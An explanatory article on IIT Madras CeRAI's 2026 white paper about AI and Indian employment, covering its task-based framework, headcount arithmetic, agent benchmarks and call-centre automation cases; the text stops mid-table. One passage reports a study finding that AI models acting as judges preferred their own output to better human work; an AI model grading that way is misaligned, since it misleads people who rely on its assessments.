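# The IIT Madras white paper on AI and jobs in India

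## What IIT Madras announced and what it published

*How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* is a white paper on artificial intelligence (AI) and employment from the Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, a public engineering university in Chennai. The paper appeared in late October 2026. Its central claim is that AI usually takes over some of the tasks in a job and seldom the whole job. A few days earlier, the institute's director, V. Kamakoti, had announced a white paper on AI and jobs with a somewhat different list of contents. The published paper is probably the one he announced or a first instalment of it, but nobody seems to have publicly confirmed either.

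### The announcement

Kamakoti spoke at a conference called "AI Governance 2026". According to Jagran's *IIT मद्रास का बड़ा कदम* (2026), a Hindi news report of 22 October, the white paper would identify the sectors where AI could affect employment, propose reskilling (training workers for a different job) so that the people affected could move to other sectors, and cover global standards for AI. The report does not give a publication date for the white paper or name the part of the institute that would write it.

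Kamakoti also announced that IIT Madras and the media company The Better India will make 500 videos on how people use AI in various fields and how it can improve their quality of life. The videos are separate from the white paper, and they are not reskilling. They may make viewers less afraid of AI or more curious about it, but they do not qualify a call-centre worker for another job. In an interview on the sidelines, Kamakoti explained that the use of AI is growing fast, so people need to know about it and India needs affordable AI products. Kamakoti added that the same rules for using AI should apply all over the world.

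The plan to name sectors at risk is a small change of tone. In 2025 Kamakoti said that AI would not take jobs away, and that people who knew nothing about it would be at a disadvantage (DT Next, *AI will not replace jobs but skills, says IIT-M director Kamakoti*, 2025). The two positions are compatible, since a sector can lose its less skilled workers while total employment does not fall. But the earlier position makes workers responsible for learning about AI, while naming sectors at risk implies that some may learn and still have to move to other work.

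### The paper

The first press reports of CeRAI's paper came out on 26 October, four days after the report of Kamakoti's speech. The following account of its contents relies on such reports, which quote the abstract at length, and not on the full text. The fullest is *IIT Madras White Paper on AI and jobs calls for India-specific labour* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS. The paper's subtitle, which describes a way of analysing by task how AI assists workers, displaces them, creates roles and alters the make-up of jobs, appears in Deshmukh's *AI導入でインドの若手雇用に危機、IITマドラス校が白書で警鐘* (2026), a Japanese-language summary of an article in the newspaper The Hindu. The reports refer only to CeRAI and "the researchers", without naming the authors, and none gives the paper's length.

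The argument depends on distinguishing six terms. A task is one unit of work within a job, such as resetting a customer's password. A job is the set of tasks one worker does for one employer. An occupation is a class of similar jobs across employers, such as accounting. Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them. Augmentation means that AI makes a worker more productive while the worker stays in charge of the work. Displacement means that workers lose work, or that employers do not hire them, because AI does the tasks.

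So a job can have high exposure and no displacement, for instance because the employer never buys the software. It is easier to make the opposite mistake and assume that automating only some tasks won't reduce employment. "AI takes tasks, not jobs" can be true and still offer little reassurance, because an employer who automates a third of the tasks in every job may hire fewer people without eliminating any kind of job.

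CeRAI complains that public debate reduces all this to one yes-or-no question, whether AI will take a given job. The researchers want to ask which tasks AI performs or reshapes in a particular case, when that displaces workers, and how employers should redesign the job. Hindustan Times' *AI may automate specific tasks, not entire jobs* (2026) reports that, according to the paper, looking at whole professions can hide how AI affects different groups of workers within them. Webindia123's *AI could change how young employees start their careers in India* (2026), a report from the news agency ANI, adds the paper's point that counting jobs created and lost leaves out changes in responsibilities, career progression, skills and productivity.

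As for method, the paper builds a taxonomy, a scheme for sorting cases into types, which works at four levels from the single task up to the labour-market outcome (what happens to employment, pay and hiring across many jobs). It then draws on Indian evidence from seven areas:

- business process outsourcing (BPO), meaning call centres, back offices and similar work done for other firms
- manufacturing
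- micro, small and medium enterprises (MSMEs)
- sanitation
- financial services
- law
- software engineering

The areas overlap because MSMEs are defined by size, not industry, so a small factory would fall under two headings. Still, they cover a wider range of work than most writing on AI and jobs, which tends to focus on white-collar work.

The boldest finding in the abstract is that "every job in our sample has had to be reimagined", by which the researchers mean that employers changed the jobs rather than simply eliminating them or keeping them as they were. The press accounts don't say how many jobs are in the sample or how the researchers picked them, so it is hard to judge how much this finding tells us. If they picked jobs in which AI was already in use, they were almost certain to find change in every one. Jobs that employers had quietly stopped filling would also be hard to find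 and study.

The central claim, that "AI rarely replaces a job wholesale", has a similar problem. It is a claim about frequency, but the researchers describe their taxonomy as a set of hypotheses and leave how widely each pattern occurs to later work. They plan systematic reviews of the evidence, analysis by sector and type of work, and field research with employers and workers, possibly extending to education and healthcare. The paper can show that partial automation happens in Indian workplaces and what forms it takes, but not yet that whole-job replacement is rare. According to Deshmukh, the researchers also acknowledge that their framework barely covers job quality, because Indian data on matters such as pay, surveillance and stress are scarce.

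The paper ends with three recommendations. India should continue to encourage the spread of AI. It should invest in research on its own labour market, which Webindia123 explains as finding out which tasks suit automation and where people remain necessary. It should also combine adoption with worker-transition pathways, which are planned routes from a shrinking role to a new one. A full pathway includes training, income support and placement, though the press accounts mention only training and reskilling.

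The first and third recommendations are slightly in tension. The faster AI spreads, the sooner workers need other jobs, and setting up a training and placement scheme takes longer than buying a software subscription. The word "pair" in the abstract suggests that the researchers see this. The summaries leave open who has to do the pairing. Webindia123 presents the pathways as something for employers to consider, which is much weaker than a public programme or a legal duty.

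### Whether this is the paper Kamakoti announced

The table sets the announcement, as Jagran reported it, beside the paper, as the press accounts describe it.

| Subject | Kamakoti's announcement | CeRAI's paper |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs at risk | The sectors where AI could affect employment | Cases from seven areas, sorted by what AI does to the tasks; a warning about entry-level jobs in IT, BPO, finance and professional services |
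| Reskilling | Measures to train affected workers for other sectors | Worker-transition pathways, as one of three recommendations |
| Global standards | Information on global standards for AI | No mention |
| Research on Indian work | No mention | A recommendation, and a plan for further studies |

The evidence that the paper is the document Kamakoti announced is mostly circumstantial. Both come from the same institute and cover the same subject, and the reports of them appeared four days apart. Kamakoti has also presented CeRAI's work in person before, launching a batch of its reports the previous year. However, none of the press accounts of the paper mentions his announcement or global standards. The closest point in the IANS account is a call for clear liability rules before employers deploy AI in regulated work, but such rules are usually set by national law.

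The announcement and the paper differ less obviously on sectors. A reader of the announcement might have expected a ranking of industries by risk. CeRAI's argument implies that such a ranking would mislead, because two jobs in the same industry can fare quite differently depending on their tasks. If this is the promised paper, the researchers answered a different and probably better question than the one Kamakoti had posed.

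A further paper could still fill the gap. CeRAI describes this one as the first step in a broader programme and says later work in the series will draw on its research into AI governance, where global standards would naturally belong. No second white paper or revised version of the first has appeared in the news since, but either could exist, because universities often post papers without telling the press.

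### CeRAI and its earlier work on employment

CeRAI belongs to the institute's Wadhwani School of Data Science and AI, and Balaraman Ravindran heads both. According to a press release from IIT Madras (2025), the centre works on AI governance in India and the Global South. It held a Conclave on AI Governance on the Chennai campus on 7 October 2025. Kamakoti announced the white paper at a different conference with a similar name in 2026.

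One of the reports that Kamakoti launched at the conclave examines how algorithms and human supervisors jointly manage gig workers, such as delivery riders and drivers who get their work through an app, according to CeRAI's *Launches at the Conclave on AI Governance*. Omir Kumar, a policy analyst at the centre, and Krishnan Narayanan, who also runs the research firm itihaasa, wrote it. They found that workers could not see how the platforms set their pay and had poor means of lodging complaints, according to Asianet Newsable's *IIT Madras Report Unpacks AI's Role in Managing India's Gig Workers* (2025). The study is about AI that manages workers rather than replacing them. Such a system can leave a delivery rider worse off without automating any of the rider's tasks, so a count of automated tasks would miss the harm.

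The same two authors, Kumar and Narayanan, had written about AI and jobs in March 2025, in *AI and the Future of Work in India*. They started from a warning in the Economic Survey, the Indian government's annual review of the economy, that ever cheaper and more capable AI threatened the existing workforce. They then discussed the choice between automation and augmentation. Their example of augmentation is an AI system that analyses each pupil's strengths and weaknesses for a teacher and drafts lesson plans to match. Drawing on the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, they argued that markets may favour automation even where augmentation would be more productive. They therefore wanted the government to support AI that helps workers instead of replacing them, through subsidies, tax exemptions and public-private partnerships.

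The three recommendations of October 2026 include nothing like that. The new paper, at least in its abstract, favours spreading AI in general and then helping the workers it unsettles, whereas the essay aimed to influence which kind of AI firms adopt in the first place. Given this difference in policy, the white paper may not represent the centre's settled view.

On 19 December 2025, the centre held another meeting, on AI awareness and skills. CeRAI's announcement, *Conclave on Strengthening Human Capital for the AI Era* (2025), places human capital at the core of India's AI strategy. The institute had thus shown an interest in AI skills before Kamakoti expressed interest in videos and reskilling the following autumn.

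### Indian work in a few figures

Most Indian workers do informal work, without a formal contract or social security. The *Roadmap On AI for Inclusive Societal Development* (2025), by the government's policy think tank NITI Aayog, puts their number at 490 million and says they get little attention in discussions of AI.

Farming remains a large employer in India and has recently been adding workers. *India's Jobs in Transition* (Ahmed, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) traced employment from 2018 to 2025 using the Periodic Labour Force Survey, India's official employment survey. Employment grew over those years, but much of the increase came from self-employment in agriculture and from low-skill occupations outside it. Displaced office workers are therefore looking for work in an economy where most new jobs have not been office jobs.

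The industries that dominate discussion of AI employ far fewer people by comparison. Information technology and business process work together provided 5.4 million jobs in 2023 and contributed 7.5% of GDP, according to the 2025-26 Economic Survey as cited in The Federal's *AI disruption targets cognitive jobs*. Another official source, NITI Aayog's *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025), gives a higher figure of over 9 million technology and customer-experience professionals. It is probably higher because it includes people who do this work in other industries, such as a bank's own programmers and helpline staff. In the roadmap's best case, which depends on India acting strategically and carrying out a policy programme, jobs could rise to 10 million in technology and 3.1 million in customer service.

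Even by the larger count, there are more than fifty informal workers for every technology or customer-service professional. BPO, software, law and finance, four of the seven areas in CeRAI's paper, thus employ only a small share of Indian workers. These workers are still unusually important because of their share of national output and because, as Deshmukh notes, IT, BPO, finance and professional services have been hiring new graduates in large numbers.

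## How the paper gets from tasks to jobs

CeRAI's framework connects AI to employment through four levels: the task, the job, the occupation and the labour-market outcome. Anyone who forecasts that AI will destroy jobs has to reason from the first level to the last, and each step requires information that the previous level does not provide.

If AI can draft the emails that a customer-service agent spends part of the day writing, that is a finding about a task. The effect on the job depends on the employer, who may have the agent answer more emails, add telephone calls to the job, or spread the remaining work over fewer agents. The effect on the occupation also depends on other employers. Some won't buy the software, and a few may win business because of it and hire. If the occupation shrinks, the effect on the labour market depends on whether the agents who lose their jobs find others. If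 they do, a count of jobs would show no loss, even if the new jobs pay less.

Reasoning from jobs back to tasks is no safer. CNA's *As AI reshapes entry-level jobs, India's IT industry grapples* (2026) reports that India's biggest IT firms are hiring far fewer new graduates, and connects this with AI changing the skills employers want. The fall in hiring is consistent with AI having taken over junior tasks, but weak demand from foreign clients could also explain it.

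The number of jobs in one kind of work can vary widely between scenarios. In NITI Aayog's jobs roadmap, customer-service jobs rise from 2–2.5 million in 2023 to 3.1 million in the best case and fall to 1.8 million in a bad case, although the work is much the same in both. *Interactions of Artificial Intelligence with India's Labour Market*, a paper from the Delhi research institute ICRIER, likewise treats the effects on employment as dependent on policy and institutions rather than fixed in advance by the technology.

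In *AI at work*, an explainer for the Brussels think tank CEPS, Nurski (2024) considers the task a good place to start but argues that jobs, processes and organisations all come between tasks and labour-market outcomes. CeRAI's framework has a level for jobs but none for processes or organisations. A process is the series of steps a firm takes to get something done, such as settling an insurance claim, and it usually involves several people's jobs. Leaving out processes matters little while AI does single tasks, but it matters more once AI can run a whole process.

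### The two regimes

CeRAI also divides the Indian jobs that AI has affected into two regimes. In one, AI has automated most of what the job requires and the worker mainly validates AI's work by checking, approving or correcting it, like a clerk who approves invoices that software has read and coded. In the other, the worker leads and uses AI as a productivity tool, like a lawyer who finds precedents with AI but decides what to argue.

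Each regime has "policy-relevant sub-types", according to the abstract as quoted in Prokerala's *IIT Madras White Paper on AI and jobs* (2026), a copy of the IANS report. None of the press accounts names them. The abstract lists three ways employers changed the jobs in the sample: augmenting single tasks, reallocating tasks, or creating a new role around operating the machine. Deshmukh gives two examples of new roles, the robot operator and the "AI escalation specialist", who takes over cases the AI cannot resolve.

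The escalation specialist fits awkwardly into the scheme. The AI handles the easy cases and the specialist handles the hard ones, so the specialist neither mainly checks the AI's output nor uses the AI as a tool. One of the unnamed sub-types may cover this arrangement, which is common enough in customer service to need its own category.

It is also unclear how to tell when AI has automated "most" of a job. *AI Adoption* (Goswami, Krishna and Chawla, 2024), a discussion document from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, lists six tasks for a call-centre agent who answers questions about health insurance. The agent greets the caller, asks for the policy number, listens to the query, looks up the policy or claim, judges whether the caller is satisfied, and passes unhappy callers to a senior colleague. If AI does the first four, it does two-thirds of the tasks by count. Splitting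 the look-up into three tasks would raise that share to three-quarters. By time, the share could be much higher or lower than two-thirds, depending on how long unhappy callers stay on the line. Hours are a better measure than a count of tasks because they don't depend on how finely the researcher divides the work.

According to the abstract, the size of the automated share depends on the structure of the tasks, the sector, regulation and the economics of access to AI. Webindia123 adds that how each business uses the technology also matters. So the same occupation can fall into different regimes at different employers. A large bank may turn its loan officers into validators while a small lender still has its own assess every application. This supports CeRAI's objection to ranking whole occupations by risk, but it also means the researchers will have to visit many employers to tell how common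 either regime is.

### Where the approach comes from

The economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane set out the idea of analysing technology by task in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003). They wanted to know why computers seemed to favour educated workers, and started from what computers do. Routine tasks follow explicit rules, so a programmer can write them as instructions. Non-routine tasks depend on judgement or experience that people cannot fully put into words. The newsletter Sendfull links this distinction to the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell".

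Autor, Levy and Murnane combined American job descriptions with data on employment from 1960 to 1998. Where computers spread, people did less routine work, more analysis and more work with other people. Much of the change took place within occupations that kept their names. An economist who only counted secretaries and bank clerks would have missed this change, and CeRAI warns against that mistake.

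AI has made the distinction between routine and non-routine work less useful for predicting automation, because a language model learns from examples and nobody has to write the rules down first. The Federal quotes a 2024 International Monetary Fund warning that AI could disrupt even high-skill occupations, and an October 2025 World Bank forecast that AI, unlike earlier waves of automation, will reach non-routine office work. CeRAI's paper relies more on the old distinction. According to Webindia123, it says workers could keep decision-making, unusual situations and accountability for outcomes. Accountability looks the safest of the three because it depends on law and on what customers accept, not only on what the software can do.

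Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, on whom Kumar and Narayanan drew in their CeRAI essay, turned the task approach into a model of the whole economy in *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018). They arrange all tasks on a line from N − 1 to N, in order of how large an advantage people have over machines. Machines do the tasks below a threshold, I, and people do those above it. In the simplest version every task receives the same share of spending, so that

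total pay = (N − I) × output.

Automation raises I, so people do a smaller share of the tasks and receive a smaller share of income. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the displacement effect. There is also a productivity effect, in which automation lowers costs and so raises output, increasing demand for the tasks that people still do. Firms also invent new tasks in which people have the advantage, which raises N.

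Whether workers gain depends on which of these effects is largest, and the model does not guarantee that they balance. Workers do worst when a machine is just good enough to replace them but hardly cheaper, because it displaces them but adds little output. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that new tasks roughly made up for displacement in the United States in the four decades after the Second World War, but that displacement was faster and new tasks came more slowly in the following three decades.

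Most studies of AI and jobs apply only half of this model. *AI at Work* (2024) describes how researchers usually score tasks or abilities for exposure to AI, then use dictionaries of occupations to add up the scores for occupations, sectors and countries. Although the theory allows for new tasks, the studies have looked only at the automation of existing ones, so they estimate I in the equation but not N. CeRAI therefore adds to this research by looking for new roles in Indian workplaces, though two job titles are not evidence of how many people hold them.

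Governments and think tanks used this approach before CeRAI did. *A Guide to Job Redesign in the Age of AI* (2020), from Singapore's data protection authority (PDPC), used the task as its basic unit because AI's direct effect is on how people perform tasks. The guide is for employers who want to redesign jobs and keep their staff, which may be one reason it is optimistic.

The closest Indian forerunner is the document by Goswami and colleagues, subtitled "Think Tasks, not Jobs". It starts from the same claim as CeRAI's paper, that AI directly takes over tasks, not jobs. It then proposes a funnel that begins with all the tasks in a job that AI can do. A firm first removes those for which the technology is immature or the return too small, then those where errors would do too much harm or nobody could check the result. Trade unions, established firms and politicians can still block the automation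 of the remaining tasks. The document gives the example of Nitin Gadkari, India's transport minister, who said he would never allow driverless cars because 8 million drivers would lose their jobs.

The funnel explains why exposure can be far higher than use. As evidence of the delay, Goswami and colleagues cite the World Economic Forum, which estimated in 2020 that machines did 33% of work and expected this to reach 47% by 2025. In its 2023 report, the share was only 34%. Those figures mostly predate the spread of language models, so they are a better guide to how firms adopt technology in general than to the current pace of adoption.

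The Takshashila Institution's *AI Adoption* (2024) also shows how easily an analyst slips from tasks back to jobs. Its table for education puts nearly everything a school or college registrar does, from data entry to handling complaints, in a single row labelled "Replace", and a teacher's whole job in another labelled "Augment". The call-centre example ends with a recommendation to consider AI for all six tasks at once, which is most of a job. The paper concludes that AI will probably displace jobs on a large scale, though slowly. CeRAI's paper starts from the same premise, but its tone is much calmer.

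### How partial automation reduces employment

An invented example shows how both can be right. An outsourcing firm employs 100 people to process insurance claims. AI takes over 40% of their hours, mostly reading documents and filling in forms, but checking its work adds back 10% of the old hours. The same number of claims then takes 70% of the old hours, or 70 people. If the firm also wins new contracts and handles 20% more claims, it needs 84 people.

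Headcount has fallen by 16%, but AI has not entirely replaced any job. The 84 people who remain are still claims processors, but their daily work has changed. The firm may have reached 84 without dismissing anyone, by leaving vacancies unfilled.

In general, headcount changes by the factor

(1 − a + v)(1 + g),

where a is the share of hours automated, v is the checking time as a share of the old hours, and g is the growth in output. Here that is 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84. To keep all 100 people the firm needs output to grow by (a − v) / (1 − a + v), which is 0.3 / 0.7, or 43%. The table shows how much depends on the checking time when AI automates 40% of the hours.

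| Checking time, as a share of old hours | Headcount, same output | Headcount, 20% more output | Output growth needed to keep everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −40% | −28% | 67% |
| 10% | −30% | −16% | 43% |
| 20% | −20% | −4% | 25% |
| 30% | −10% | +8% | 11% |

Growth of 43% is hard to achieve through a price cut. Suppose the AI costs nothing, wages are the firm's only expense, and the firm passes the whole saving on to its clients. The price then falls by 30%, and clients have to buy 43% more, which leaves their total spending unchanged. If wages are only half the firm's costs, the price falls by 15%, and buying 43% more raises clients' total spending by 21%. Demand for some services might grow that much, but demand for claims processing probably wouldn't, since lower prices don't increase the number of accidents that lead to claims.

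The firm could still grow by taking contracts from competitors, but the competitors would then need fewer people. A case study at the firm level would show employment rising alongside the use of AI, while employment at the industry level fell.

The formula leaves out some things that protect workers. It assumes that an employer can pool the time saved and cut whole jobs. This is easy with 100 claims processors, but a shop that saves 30% of its only bookkeeper's time still needs a bookkeeper. The formula also assumes that nobody uses the spare time to do the work better, for example by reading claims more carefully. Finally, it leaves out new tasks other than checking. An employer who finds enough of these can keep everyone even if the old work does not grow.

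Headcount can rise or fall under either of CeRAI's two regimes. Suppose AI is only a tool, and it saves programmers 25% of their hours but adds back 5% for checking. If output grows by 10%, the firm needs 12% fewer programmers, though those who remain are still in charge of the work. Now suppose AI does 80% of a translation job and checking takes 20% of the old hours. If cheaper translation triples demand, the firm needs 20% more people, all of them mainly validators. These figures are invented too, but both cases are plausible.

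The formula also treats every hour of work alike, regardless of who can do it. Autor and Neil Thompson addressed this in *Expertise* (2025) by asking whether automation removes the expert or the inexpert tasks from an occupation. When it removes the inexpert tasks, the remaining work is harder and fewer people qualify, so pay tends to rise and employment to fall. When it removes the expert tasks, more people can do the job, so pay tends to fall and employment can rise.

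Their example is how computers changed the work of two kinds of clerk in the United States. Accounting clerks lost simple tasks such as data entry and kept the ones that needed problem-solving, and their pay rose while their numbers fell. Inventory clerks lost the more demanding parts of their job, and their pay fell while their numbers rose. A measure of exposure would have given both jobs the same score.

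In the validation regime, the effect on jobs depends on how much expertise the checking takes. If checking an AI's contract review takes an experienced lawyer, firms will want fewer and better-paid people. If it means comparing two columns on a screen, many more people can do it and it will pay badly. CeRAI's description of the human role as "reduced largely to validation" suggests the second kind, but validation could be either. Similarly, AI that handles a call centre's simple calls leaves the skilled ones to agents, whereas AI that tells agents what to say makes their own knowledge less valuable.

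The slogan that AI automates tasks, not jobs, is therefore compatible with large job losses. Aiyar (2026), in *AI reads the pink slip. Politicians don't*, a column in The New Indian Express, agrees that AI takes over tasks first but concludes that "jobs follow". That conclusion is too hasty as a general rule because it ignores growth in output, but it summarizes the arithmetic more fairly than the reassuring headlines about CeRAI's paper. *AI to Benefit 48% of India's Non-Agricultural Workforce* (2026) reports separate Goldman Sachs estimates that AI could perform 9–17% of tasks and that 8–12% of jobs are at risk of substitution, but neither is a forecast of headcount.

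### Whether the checking will last

In the example, checking keeps 12 people in work, since without it the firm would need 72 people instead of 84. The job of a worker in the validation regime depends almost entirely on checking. But checking is itself a task that AI may take over.

This can happen even if nobody builds an AI checker. Goswami and colleagues define expected harm as the probability of an error multiplied by the damage it does, and expect firms to keep a person in the loop where expected harm is high. It falls as AI makes fewer errors. In another invented case, a wrongly settled claim costs the firm 5,000 rupees and AI gets 2% of claims wrong. Errors then cost an average of 100 rupees per claim, so a 40-rupee check is worth paying for if it catches at least 40% of them. If the error rate drops to 0.5%, errors cost 25 rupees per claim, and even a perfect check costs more than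 it saves. The firm will then stop checking most claims, although some will still be wrong.

AI checkers would speed this up. If they cut human checking time in the main example from 10% of the old hours to 2%, the firm would need 74 people instead of 84.

This will probably take a while. A checker is useful only if it catches mistakes that the original worker missed, and two copies of one model are likely to miss the same things. Models also seem to be biased judges. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026), a November study by the research group Epoch AI, found that models preferred their own output to better human work. A firm could reduce these problems by having one company's model check another's, but a model that doesn't recognise better work is a weak substitute for an experienced supervisor.

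The law may keep validation in place after the technology no longer needs it, by requiring a named person to answer for a loan refusal or a medical report. But that doesn't preserve many jobs, because one accountable officer can sign for thousands of decisions after checking a small sample. The validators who keep their jobs will probably be those who deal with rare but very serious errors. In high-volume work where errors are minor, which includes much of BPO, validation seems more like a step toward full automation, and a worker who retrains for it may soon have to retrain again.

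### From tasks to workflows

The other weak point is treating the task as the unit of change. AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, can increasingly take on a whole workflow, meaning a series of tasks that leads to a finished result. CeRAI's researchers concede that as AI moves towards making decisions and executing workflows, "the unit of change may itself shift from the task towards the workflow" (Prokerala quotes the passage in full). They add that the effect on the job will still depend on the mechanisms in their paper, and they leave how AI agency interacts with those mechanisms to later research.

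The unit of analysis matters because some tasks exist only to connect other tasks. For example, an office worker processing a claim copies a figure from an email into a form, tells a colleague that the form is ready, and records both steps in a spreadsheet. An analyst who scores these tasks separately will ask whether AI can do each one, but an AI agent that settles the claim from start to finish makes several of them unnecessary.

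A workflow also divides work differently from a list of tasks. Suppose an office spends 20 minutes on each of 600 simple claims and an hour on each of 400 difficult ones, or 600 hours in all. An agent that settles all the simple claims handles 60% of the claims and saves a third of the hours. People still read, assess and pay the difficult claims, so a task-by-task survey of the remaining workers would produce the same list as before, and someone reading it might conclude that little had changed. The headcount formula still works in this case because a is a share of hours, however the employer divides the work, but CeRAI's classification by tasks is more likely to miss the change.

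An agent's errors accumulate over the steps of a workflow. If it gets each step right 97% of the time and the steps are independent, it completes a ten-step workflow without a mistake only 74% of the time. An agent that notices and corrects its own errors can do better, but high scores on single tasks do not mean it will complete whole workflows as reliably.

Agents can now do a good deal of ordinary office work. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, a model it has since updated, lists filling in online forms, updating customer records and organising a calendar. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, Astra scored 72.6% at a simulated speed of roughly 40 minutes per task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Updating customer records is a large part of many Indian back-office jobs, so these results are more relevant to BPO than the better-known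 results in mathematics.

AI looks less capable when tested on real jobs. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives three reasons why ordinary benchmarks overstate what AI can do at work. Developers often calibrate them against earlier models rather than people, choose tasks that are easy to grade, and sometimes train models for the test. Epoch therefore tested AI on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The model had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch graded the results as it would an employee's.

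The exercise grew out of researcher Anson Ho's attempt to automate his own job that February. AI failed every task, though Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade. In the larger test, published on the same day as the first reports of CeRAI's paper, the two best models averaged 65%.

Newer models were available to test by 17 November. Hong reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more. None of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

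For now this is good evidence for CeRAI's central claim, at least for research work, because AI did much of each task but could not yet take over the job. A score of 82% does not mean that an employer can automate 82% of the hours. Someone still has to find and fix what is wrong, which may take nearly as long as doing the work from the start. In the formula, v is high, which keeps the researchers employed, but v could fall quickly. The best average score rose by 17 points in about three weeks, if the two rounds are comparable.

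The result also may not hold for a call centre. Epoch's staff do varied work with few fixed procedures, whereas a BPO worker often follows the client's written script, and the client may accept a lower standard than Epoch does. An agent that fails at Epoch's research may therefore still be good enough to change a customer's address.

Results also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 professional tasks in areas such as finance, law, chip design and software engineering. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, although they found it poor at software engineering. Nine days earlier, Epoch had placed Astra well behind Fable 5.2. Two careful attempts to measure AI at real work disagree about which model is better, which is one reason to look at particular tasks and workflows before predicting what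 will happen to a job.

Kan and colleagues also argue that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks. This matters more in India than in the United States because the wage an employer saves is lower. An agent that can do a Chennai clerk's whole workflow may still cost more than the clerk, which protects the clerk's job only until a cheaper model can do the same work.

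## Why employers automate, with cases from Indian industries

Employers automate work for several reasons, including to save on clerks' wages. CeRAI's researchers found five reasons that recur across their cases and recommend a different response to each, according to Prokerala.

| Why the employer acts | What CeRAI recommends |
|---|---|
| To cut costs | Support workers who have to move, and watch for over-automation |
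| To do things that only the most advanced ("frontier") models can do | Make those models affordable as well as available |
| To meet regulatory requirements | Settle who is liable before anyone deploys the AI |
| To take people out of dangerous work | Provide funding that does not depend on cost savings |
| To repair service after an earlier attempt at automation failed | Accept that automation has limits |

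Repairing bad service is an odd item on this list, because an employer doing so is usually automating less, for instance by bringing back human agents. The list also omits an obvious reason to automate, which is to produce more. A software firm that tells its developers to double their output with AI may not want to cut its wage bill, and a firm that automates to grow is more likely to keep its staff.

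The press accounts don't define over-automation. It could mean automating so much that service gets worse, or replacing people with software that is barely cheaper, which is the worst case for workers in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model. A firm has a reason to correct the first kind because it loses customers, but a government would have to watch for the second, since the firm still saves a little money by dismissing a lot of people.

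The responses can also work against each other. According to Deshmukh's summary, AI for Indian languages handles nuance and switching between languages poorly. A call centre whose customers mix Tamil and English may therefore need a frontier model, where a cheap one would be enough for English. If India makes frontier models affordable, this call centre can automate work that its agents' language skills had protected. The agents then need the support that CeRAI recommends for workers whose employers are cutting costs.

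Employers often automate for several reasons at once. A chatbot that answers customers at night saves money and improves the service. If public funding is available for safety but not for cost-cutting, employers will tend to say they are automating for safety. Officials would do better to check how injuries and headcount changed than to ask employers why they automated.

The press accounts name the paper's seven areas but describe few cases from them. Besides the robot operators and escalation specialists, they mainly mention tasks AI can take over, such as resetting passwords, checking basic contracts and writing routine code. The cases below come from other sources.

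### Call centres

LimeChat, a company in Bengaluru, sells customer-service chatbots. Reuters' *Meet the AI chatbots replacing India's call-center workers* (2025) reports the company's claim that clients using them can need 80% fewer workers to handle 10,000 monthly queries. In BusinessWorld's version of the article, co-founder Gupta said LimeChat had helped automate 5,000 jobs across India. Gupta also said its bots handled 70% of clients' customer complaints and expected that share to reach 90–95% within a year.

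These are a vendor's claims, and they don't fit together well. A bot that takes 70% of the queries presumably takes the easier ones. If each remaining query needs 50% more time than the old average, people still work 45% of the old hours, so the client can cut its staff by 55%, not 80%. "Handled" may also include conversations in which the customer gave up. Aiyar, writing a year after Reuters, says AI agents at LimeChat and its rival Haptik handle 95% of queries. LimeChat may have reached its target by then, or people may have repeated the target as if it had already been met.

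Gupta said that a client paying 100,000 rupees a month automates the jobs of at least 15 agents. That is less than 7,000 rupees per agent, well below a normal call-centre wage even in India. At that price, automating 5,000 jobs would bring LimeChat about 400 million rupees a year, or roughly $4.6 million. Its revenue in 2024 was $1.5 million, according to The Tatva, an Indian news site that retold the Reuters story. LimeChat may have grown quickly in 2025, clients may have paid much less per job, or the count of 5,000 may be too high.

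Some Indian employers have gone further than partial automation. The Media Ant, an advertising agency in Bengaluru, replaced its six-person call centre with a voice bot called Neha and cut its total staff by 40%, The Tatva reports. In 2023 Suumit Shah, the founder of the Indian software company Dukaan, boasted on Twitter that he had replaced 90% of the customer support team with chatbots, which he presented as a gain in efficiency, according to Fortune (2023). Both cases fall under cost-cutting on CeRAI's list, and neither report describes any help for the people who lost their jobs.

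AI can also help call-centre agents without replacing them. Independent on Saturday's *Indian call centres are using AI to sound American* (2025) describes a Gurgaon call centre, run by the French company Teleperformance, where agents still do all the talking but use software that makes them sound American. Much broader evidence comes from a 2025 study cited in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), which found that AI assistance raised the number of issues support workers resolved per hour by 15%, with less experienced workers gaining most. At that rate, an employer could handle the same number of issues with 13% fewer hours, compared with the 80% reduction that LimeChat advertises. Assistants and replacements both count as AI in customer service, but which one a call centre buys makes a large difference to its staff.

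The accent software could even bring work to India. Fortune (2026) reports research that found an early AI translation feature on eBay increased international exports by 17.5%. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told the magazine that AI may now be having a similar effect on labour, because lower language barriers make it easier to trade across borders. But an eBay seller still has a product to sell after AI translates the listing, whereas a client may not need an agent in either country if the same technology can also hold the conversation.

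Employment figures for the Indian industry show a sharp slowdown. Business process management, which covers call centres, payroll and data handling, employs 1.65 million people in India, according to a Reuters report in the Taipei Times (2025). It gives figures from the staffing firm TeamLease Digital for the number of workers the industry added, after subtracting those who left:

| Period | Net growth in headcount |
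|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 177,000 |
| 2022–23 | 130,000 |
| Each of the next two years | Under 17,000 |

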